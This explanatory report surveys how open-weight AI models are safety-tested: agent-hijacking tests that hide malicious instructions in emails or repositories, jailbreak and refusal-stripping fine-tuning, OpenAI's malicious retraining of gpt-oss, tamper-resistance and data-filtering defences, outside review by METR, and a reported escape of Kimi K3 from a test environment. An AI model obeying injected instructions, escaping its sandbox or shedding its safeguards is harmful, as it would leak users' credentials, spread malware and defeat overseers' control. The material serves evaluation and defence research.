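An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to read email, edit files or run programs. Agents need their own tests because they can do damage directly, and because they read material that strangers have written.

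NIST calls prompt injection against an agent, for example through an email, a website or a code repository, "agent hijacking". To test for it safely, evaluators build a simulated workplace, give the agent an ordinary task, hide a malicious instruction in the data and see whether the agent carries it out. NIST ran an early round of these tests with AgentDojo, a free set of simulations from ETH Zurich in which the agent works in an office, a travel service, a bank or the messaging program Slack.

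In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. A buyer would also want the underlying rates, because R1-0528's rate could still be low if the American models' rate was very low.

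CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 show that a model can resist public hijacking attacks and still be vulnerable to a more determined attacker. The evaluators collected 31 public attacks and, for each model and situation, picked the one that had worked best in a trial run. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The evaluators then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

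Models also behave differently as agents when the user is the one who might do harm. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. Yet it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) over up to 300 turns. The tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work legitimately, so this isn't clearly a fault. But a developer who tested the model only with questions would have had a poor idea of how much hacking help it gives. Scale advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

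### Grading the answers

Paying people to read tens of thousands of replies is too expensive, so most large tests use language models as judges. A judge given only a general instruction to look for harm can easily make mistakes. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, reduces that risk by giving a panel of judges a separate marking guide for each prompt.

A reply can comply with a request and still be of little use, so CAISI graded compliance and detail separately in its tests of GLM-5.2. Jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the replies, perhaps because a disguised request confuses the model as well as getting past its refusals. CAISI's biology test did not check whether answers were accurate, so a detailed answer would have counted against the model even if it was wrong.

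Graders also need to count mistaken refusals. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. In cybersecurity, most of the people it refused would be developers, students and defenders. Fortress pairs each dangerous prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless ones.

### Repair and retesting

If the tests find a weakness, the developer can train the model on examples of better behaviour and run the tests again. Scale did this with Nvidia's Nemotron models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The first round of training used dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from Scale's red team. It cut Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's Fortress risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Later rounds cut the risk score to 15.3, but the score for mistaken refusals of harmless requests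 rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

Scale also built a test of profiling, in which a model ranks or sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion or national origin. Another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% afterwards, while still completing 99.8% of the matching lawful tasks. It declined 54% in tenant screening and law enforcement, two areas that Scale had left out of the training data, so it had evidently learned something more general than the training examples. It still failed to decline about four in ten profiling requests.

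Scale supplied training data, devised the tests and reported the scores, so an outside team with new prompts could check the model more independently. Any retest should also cover harms the repair did not target, because every round of training changes the weights and may bring back an old weakness.

### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it combines shared definitions of risk, tests for measuring those risks, and training methods for reducing them. The definitions come from the Microsoft and Nvidia taxonomy, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has also built into its Safety Index. The index compares open and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests.

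Cisco, Scale, Hugging Face and the model developer Reflection are among the contributors. Cisco supplied models and tools for areas such as code security, personal data and tracing a model's origin, according to *助力 AI 管控* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is developing monitors with Nvidia that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity. These could eventually supplement tests that examine only the model's replies.

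Shared definitions should at least stop two testers from using one name for different harms. Their scores are comparable only if they also use the same prompts, attacker, number of attempts and judge. Otherwise, results can differ as widely as Meta's two StrongREJECT figures for the same version of Muse Spark.

Many of the contributors have a stake in the results. Nvidia, Microsoft and Reflection publish their own open-weight models, while Cisco and Scale sell security or testing services. Nvidia has put the tools on GitHub, where outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also train their models on published tests. Fortress keeps some of its prompts private for this reason.

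### What a low score leaves open

A model's refusals are weak evidence of its skill. A model that refuses 99% of hacking requests may be very good or very bad at hacking, which matters once somebody removes the refusals. To measure skill, CAISI separately tested the closed American models with their outer filters switched off, though the refusals trained into the models stayed in place. Meta went further by testing its "helpful-only" copy of Muse Spark, which had no refusal training.

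None of these scores applies to a model that someone has retrained. CAISI calls its prompt-only results for GLM-5.2 a "lower bound" on misuse because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. In CAISI's 2026 refusal tests, the closed models ran with the filters that the public gets, while GLM-5.2 ran from its weights alone. The comparison reflects what users encounter, but the filters may explain part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models.

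A red team can also overlook a harm. For its work on Nemotron, Scale chose its four areas because open models scored poorly in them or no public test existed. Without a profiling test, Bolt could have passed every other check while complying with more than nine in ten profiling requests.

Planted backdoors are especially easy to miss because a list of harmful requests is unlikely to contain the trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia write in their guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. But a valid signature would not expose a backdoor that entered the weights during the developer's own training.

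## How do developers test what the model becomes after others retrain it?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the retrained copies.

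### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The result depends on how capable an attacker the testers assume. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. It also assumed the group could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch; a group that could would have little need to download one. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, with the software the company uses to train its own reasoning models.

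OpenAI retrained the model in two ways. The first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The second trained it to be better at biology or hacking. Many people can remove a model's refusals, but doing so only exposes what the model can already do. Adding skill takes data, money and expertise, so OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker.

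The researchers judged retrained versions of gpt-oss against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets a "High" level for three kinds of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers did not retrain gpt-oss for the third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, because they judged the model far from High and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

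### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk in earlier OpenAI work. They also trained it on biology data from public collections, OpenAI's own collections and human experts. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task where it was furthest behind experts in early experiments.

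The researchers then used four benchmarks to compare the retrained model with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
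| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher |

The biggest change came on Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Much of that gain came from the model no longer refusing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the loss of refusals, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars might achieve much of it.

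The retrained model still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols. TroubleshootingBench is probably the best evidence of this, because the model cannot have memorised the answers. Biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves, none of which are online, then described what would happen if somebody got a step wrong.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, so the results do not show how far ahead gpt-oss was of the best open-weight model on its release date.

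### Hacking

The researchers trained the cyber version on 264 exercises from security competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system or file to find hidden text. The exercises ranged from high-school to university level, though some had no assigned level. The researchers held back the professional-level exercises for the final test. They let the model browse the web but blocked sites with published solutions.

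After the training, scores on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss still scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints.

Web browsing and the removal of refusals had both helped in biology, but neither helped with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned a promising approach too early.

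This makes the cyber result less reassuring. If a general weakness at long tasks was limiting the model, a later model that handles them better could become better at hacking without any malicious training. Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark 1.1 solve about 93% of the Cybench exercises, which suggests that something like this has happened.

### How much do repeated attempts help?

A real attacker can make repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

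The simplest way to think about this is to suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Setting this to 0.75 with k = 367 gives p of about 0.0038, or roughly 0.4%. Some challenges are much harder than others, so 0.4% is not the share of professional challenges the model solves on its first try.

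In an invented set of 100 challenges, a model has a 20% chance of solving each of the 50 easy ones on any try and a 0.2% chance of solving each of the 50 hard ones. It would solve about 10 challenges on the first try and about 48 within 12 tries. By then it has solved nearly all the easy ones, and progress slows sharply. To reach 75, it must solve half of the hard ones, which takes about 346 tries. A second model with a 0.4% success rate on every challenge would solve fewer than 5 within 12 tries. Both models need around 350 tries to reach 75%, but the first is far more useful to an attacker who makes only a few.

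The paper's formula partly accounts for this by replacing k with k^α, where α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would count as only about 19 independent ones. The formula still assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge, but it may never solve one that requires a skill it lacks. The figure of 367 is also an extrapolation, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive.

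Someone searching published source code for flaws on their own computers can feasibly make several hundred attempts. Wallace and colleagues point out that this many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Repeated attempts are also useful in hacking because the attacker can usually see whether one worked. In biology, the researchers had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, which did not improve its scores.

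### Did the results justify the release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this retraining, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was "limited".

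The claim about High is the weaker of the two. The researchers tried hard, but several things could have made the retrained model look less dangerous than a real attacker's version:

- The training data was fairly small and had gaps. The hacking exercises, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The model worked with basic tools, although other research had found that more elaborate set-ups, in which a model delegates tasks to copies of itself, can raise performance.
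- OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the researchers did not try putting it back.

The margin for error was also small. The retrained model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology. The retrained model scored below o3 on most benchmarks, but those scores do not show how much more training gpt-oss would have needed to reach High.

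The researchers compared a retrained gpt-oss, at its most dangerous, with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen as published. An attacker could have retrained those open-weight models too, which would have narrowed or closed the gap. The study therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss added, unless gpt-oss was much easier to retrain than the others.

The researchers also tested a near-final checkpoint rather than the published one. They say its capabilities were similar, and the last few steps of training seem unlikely to have changed the conclusion, but the figures do not exactly match those in the model card. Outside commenters on the study included METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

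### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk than it had for its earlier releases, and Meta later used the same argument for Glimmer. For a single release, the argument is hard to fault if the developer has compared the models properly, because withholding a model protects nobody when an equally capable one is already public.

Small increases like the one SecureBio found can add up quickly. If each new model scored four points above the best open-weight model already available, ten releases would raise the best score from 40 to 80 without anyone having to decide whether a model that scores 80 should be public. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider absolute risk, or a series of releases could take open-weight models to High or beyond.

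Absolute risk means the harm a model could do, regardless of what else is available. A developer that takes it seriously needs limits that stay the same when a rival publishes a stronger model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose such limits in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and the model developer Z.AI. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer suspends the release. The framework also sets stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same measured ability, because more people can modify them and nobody can monitor their use.

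Tse and colleagues still use marginal risk to decide how thoroughly to test a model, and they want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated progress justifies a different threshold. They also want developers to consider staged release. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model more widely through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

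If one developer ignores a limit on absolute risk, attackers can download its public model while other developers hold theirs back. This drawback is a reason to get more developers to accept the limit, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is tolerable.

### What has changed since gpt-oss

Open-weight models are much stronger than they were in August 2025. Russinovich writes in *Fool's Gold* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 approach the strongest closed systems. The conclusion about gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about models released today. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

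Removing refusals has also become easier. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that its journalists had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to the syndicated article in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Those figures are his own, and a download does not mean that anyone misused the model. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its models rigorously before launch.

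Someone else has already done the retraining for most people, so developers can no longer assume that only skilled attackers will have a version without refusals.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of tampering with a model on 21 open-weight models. Some trained the model on harmful data, some trained it on harmless data to imitate an honest company adapting a model, and one disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each model and method, the researchers searched through 40 settings for the one that did the most damage, as a determined attacker would.

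The testers scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. They rejected any attack that cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, since a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost the relevant knowledge poses little threat. Within that limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning that combined harmful examples with a jailbreak. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company could accidentally remove some of its model's refusals.

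The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models leading, which overstates their standing. None had more than about 8 billion weights, and five were experimental versions of the same Llama model. The researchers also ran a few attacks on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, which were just as easy to tamper with.

TamperBench measures how readily a retrained model helps with harm and roughly how convincing its answers are, but it does not check whether those answers would work. OpenAI's gpt-oss study tests the model's skill at harmful tasks, which costs more and requires specialists. A developer planning to publish a strong model needs the skill test most, because the developer can assume that retraining will remove the model's refusals.

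### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers have tried to make refusals hard for an attacker to train away. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful.

These defences have mostly done badly in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on such methods often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while independent red teams have found that the best hold for only several hundred. In TamperBench's tests, TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model's general knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, a loss few developers would accept. Some defences did better against a weakened attack with very little harmful data, so they may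 give some protection against accidents. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning can also recover much of the harmful behaviour, and that no defence it tested fully prevents this.

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. His method trains the model to behave normally as published but to give fluent, subtly wrong answers to dangerous requests if someone removes the refusals, so that the attacker cannot trust it. Seven of the eight models he tested met his targets. For those seven, an AI judge rated between 51% and 90% of the answers to new dangerous requests as fatally flawed.

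An attacker can get around this defence by asking many times and combining the answers. Combining 64 answers per question recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test questions on one model, and considerably more on some others. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the model is public, or if the attacker has correct information from elsewhere. An outside team that removed the refusals to measure the model's skill might also get the false answers and conclude that the model knows less than it does.

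### Filtering the training data

All these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on enormous amounts of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A developer could instead remove the dangerous material from the text before training begins.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last part of training and keep the harmless ones.

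The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, with no apparent loss in other areas. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. To measure this properly, the researchers had to repair WMDP, a multiple-choice test that also appears in Meta's safety reports. In the original test, a model could get 46% of the biology questions right by always choosing the longest of the four answers.

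Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the text could also read it without the model's help. That is fair for simple facts, but a model might still help someone understand and apply it.

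The most serious objection is that the 10,000 steps would cost an attacker less than $100 in computing time, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, which ranks data filtering among its most important techniques, worked on both papers.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored this ability in every size of model. For the largest, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet.

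Whether $100 is too little depends on the attacker. The group that OpenAI imagined, with at least a million dollars, could easily afford it. A free tool that strips out refusals cannot add knowledge the model never had, so someone who downloads one would also need a suitable collection of dangerous text and the skill to train a model on it. Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding that data in their estimate. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but good instructions for making a weapon may be much harder to collect.

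Researchers are trying to make filtering harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. The resulting model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Their model had only a billion weights. If the same multiple applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost of reversing the filtering would rise from about $50 to about $1,000, which a determined individual could still easily afford.

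Filtering can also remove too much or too little. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents also discards useful text. Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it. A light filter may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

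A developer that filters its training data still has to test the finished model by retraining it, and some of that retraining should use the material that was filtered out, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues listed retraining on filtered material among the things that might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than their tests showed.

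## What do outside experts see, and what do they change?

OpenAI's own staff designed the gpt-oss retraining experiments and ran most of the tests. Before the release, the company asked three outsiders to check the method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang.

The term "external testing" covers several arrangements that give outsiders very different access. In a methodology review, outsiders read the developer's plans and results and suggest improvements, often without using the model. In a test through an API, they send tasks to a model that runs on someone else's servers. Testers who have the weights can run the model privately, choose its settings and retrain it. In a public contest, anyone may look for faults, usually after release, and the developer rewards the best finds.

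METR reviewed the method, and SecureBio tested a retrained copy of the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio used standard benchmarks, long biological design tasks and manual red-teaming, and found that the retrained model fell short of o3 in overall reliability and depth.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its public account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, transcripts of tests, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way as the open-weight model, so the reviewers were not commenting on results from the open-weight model itself.

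OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the comments. This is better than the usual order, in which outsiders see the study once it is finished and can criticize it but not change it.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could usefully propose. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or add a test. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That is long enough to add a dataset or rerun a benchmark, but probably too short to recruit novices and watch them attempt laboratory work with the model's help, which would give much stronger evidence about biological risk.

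METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for information and one low-priority suggestion for reducing risk. It classed six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three of four biology tests, so METR thought a model's ProtocolQA score might decide whether OpenAI rated it High.

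| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested every model | Implemented |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computation at test time | Published a plot | Implemented |
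| State what computing power, expertise and data a less well-resourced attacker would have | Defined the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Report refusals before and after retraining, and separate them from lack of skill | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the role of ProtocolQA but not the criteria | Partially addressed |

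Some of these changes improved the evidence considerably. The inflated ProtocolQA scores would have made every model look better at laboratory work than it was. OpenAI also lists a new, unpublished test of protocol debugging, apparently TroubleshootingBench, among its responses to the reviewers.

### Did OpenAI adopt eight recommendations or nine?

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight adopted: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information.

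The ninth is probably the request for clear High criteria. OpenAI's appendix lists it as implemented because the company "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR counts it as only partially addressed and leaves it out of the total. If that is the ninth, the two organisations agree on what OpenAI did but not on whether it was enough.

The model card has no separate figure for METR. In it, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 they labelled highly urgent. These numbers don't match METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, but six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or split others. Its appendix describes ten adopted items rather than 11, so the descriptions are a better guide than the totals.

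OpenAI's and METR's descriptions differ in places. OpenAI says it added plots for both biology and hacking showing how scores rise with repeated trials. METR found such plots for one evaluation but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations. One was to run every test with a more elaborate set-up that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this on part of the work and expected little more from it. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the High criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it thought the test provided information that no other test did.

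The remaining proposal was to score closed and open models together, taking an answer from elsewhere whenever the closed model refused. An attacker could do this by using the best closed model for innocent-looking steps and an open one for the rest. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the exercise would show little about real malicious work. That is a fair objection to running the comparison on those tasks, but it doesn't settle how much an attacker could gain by combining models.

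### The High threshold and the deleted passage

METR asked which results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. That matches its Preparedness Framework, which also allows for judgment. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, or how it had chosen or registered them.

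Some of the markers are public. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below it. But they can't tell how many such markers a model must pass to count as High, or whether OpenAI adjusted that rule after seeing the results. Pre-registration is meant to prevent such adjustments, but it persuades outsiders only if someone independent holds a copy of the rule. METR suggests a workable compromise in which the developer may update its thresholds but shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that relies on them.

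OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage describing differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed the passage, which was part of its discussion of OpenAI's response on the High criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change, and it deserves credit for disclosing the edit. Still, the cut concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished.

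OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's capabilities as a whole or to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also did not assess attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes its own version for others to build on. On the thresholds, METR's task was to check whether OpenAI had stated its reasons clearly and gathered the evidence properly, not whether the reasons were right.

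METR's name in the model card is evidence that competent outsiders improved the tests, but not that they would have approved the release.

### Kimi K3 between launch and publication

Beijing-based Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

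The institutes used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It awards credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an attack. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

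| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at it, so anyone could now download a more capable hacking model. It was still well behind the closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

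Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because ten attempts are very few, a standard 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker making seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

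The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through. TechInformed points out that a completed run shows the model can finish under those conditions, but doesn't show how reliably it could attack a real company.

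When the institutes gave Kimi K3 long practical tasks, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. Mistral found that the same model refused 94% of harmful cyber requests, but Mistral took its prompts from benchmarks of malicious requests. GLM-5.2 similarly refused plainly malicious questions but helped with agent tasks.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer filters off, so the practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than the gap in scores.

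### Could the assessment have affected the release?

Moonshot could in principle have postponed the release, since the findings came out four days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. But four days is too short to retrain a model and test it again. Moonshot had already announced the date, and neither government could require a Beijing company to change it. Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July as planned, according to Callahan (2026) in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*.

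The assessment was more useful to network defenders. Before publication, they learned roughly what the downloadable model could do and that it had not yet matched the best closed systems at writing exploits.

The assessment was also limited. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than the estimates for other models. AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier open-weight models once the weights were public, so the fuller comparison had to wait until the release could no longer be reversed.

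### Testing after the weights are out

Most government reviews of open-weight models happen after release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it later that month. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its full assessment 8 July.

Reviewing an open-weight model after its release has advantages. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai, signing an agreement or showing Z.ai the test questions. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test on the same weights, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn the version the reviewers used.

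But reviewers who have the weights do not necessarily make full use of them. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. It made no special effort to improve their performance, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. Specialist retraining like OpenAI's would be a far stronger test of the same weights.

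AISI found that the two open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use the gap to plan, since it suggests how long they have before abilities now confined to closed models appear in ones that anyone can download. The finding can also inform the next release decision, but it came too late to affect the release of the models in the study.

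Flaws found after release are also awkward to disclose. With a closed model, a tester can report a jailbreak privately and wait for a fix. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, writes in *Security Stress Test* that once someone shares a working bypass for an open-weight model, people can misuse it indefinitely. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can fix and to share unfixed or unfixable ones with the wider community, so that companies and policymakers know about them. Attackers may read those reports too, but withholding a bypass protects users only until attackers find it themselves, which may not take long for a popular model.

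Wider use also turns up behaviour that a short assessment misses. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Congressman Khanna (2026) cites press reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet during external performance testing. The July assessment does not report any such escape.

### The public contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI announced a red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund on 5 August 2025, the day it published gpt-oss. Contestants attacked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, which can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), each entry could describe up to five problems and had to include a reproducible report. Contestants had until 26 August.

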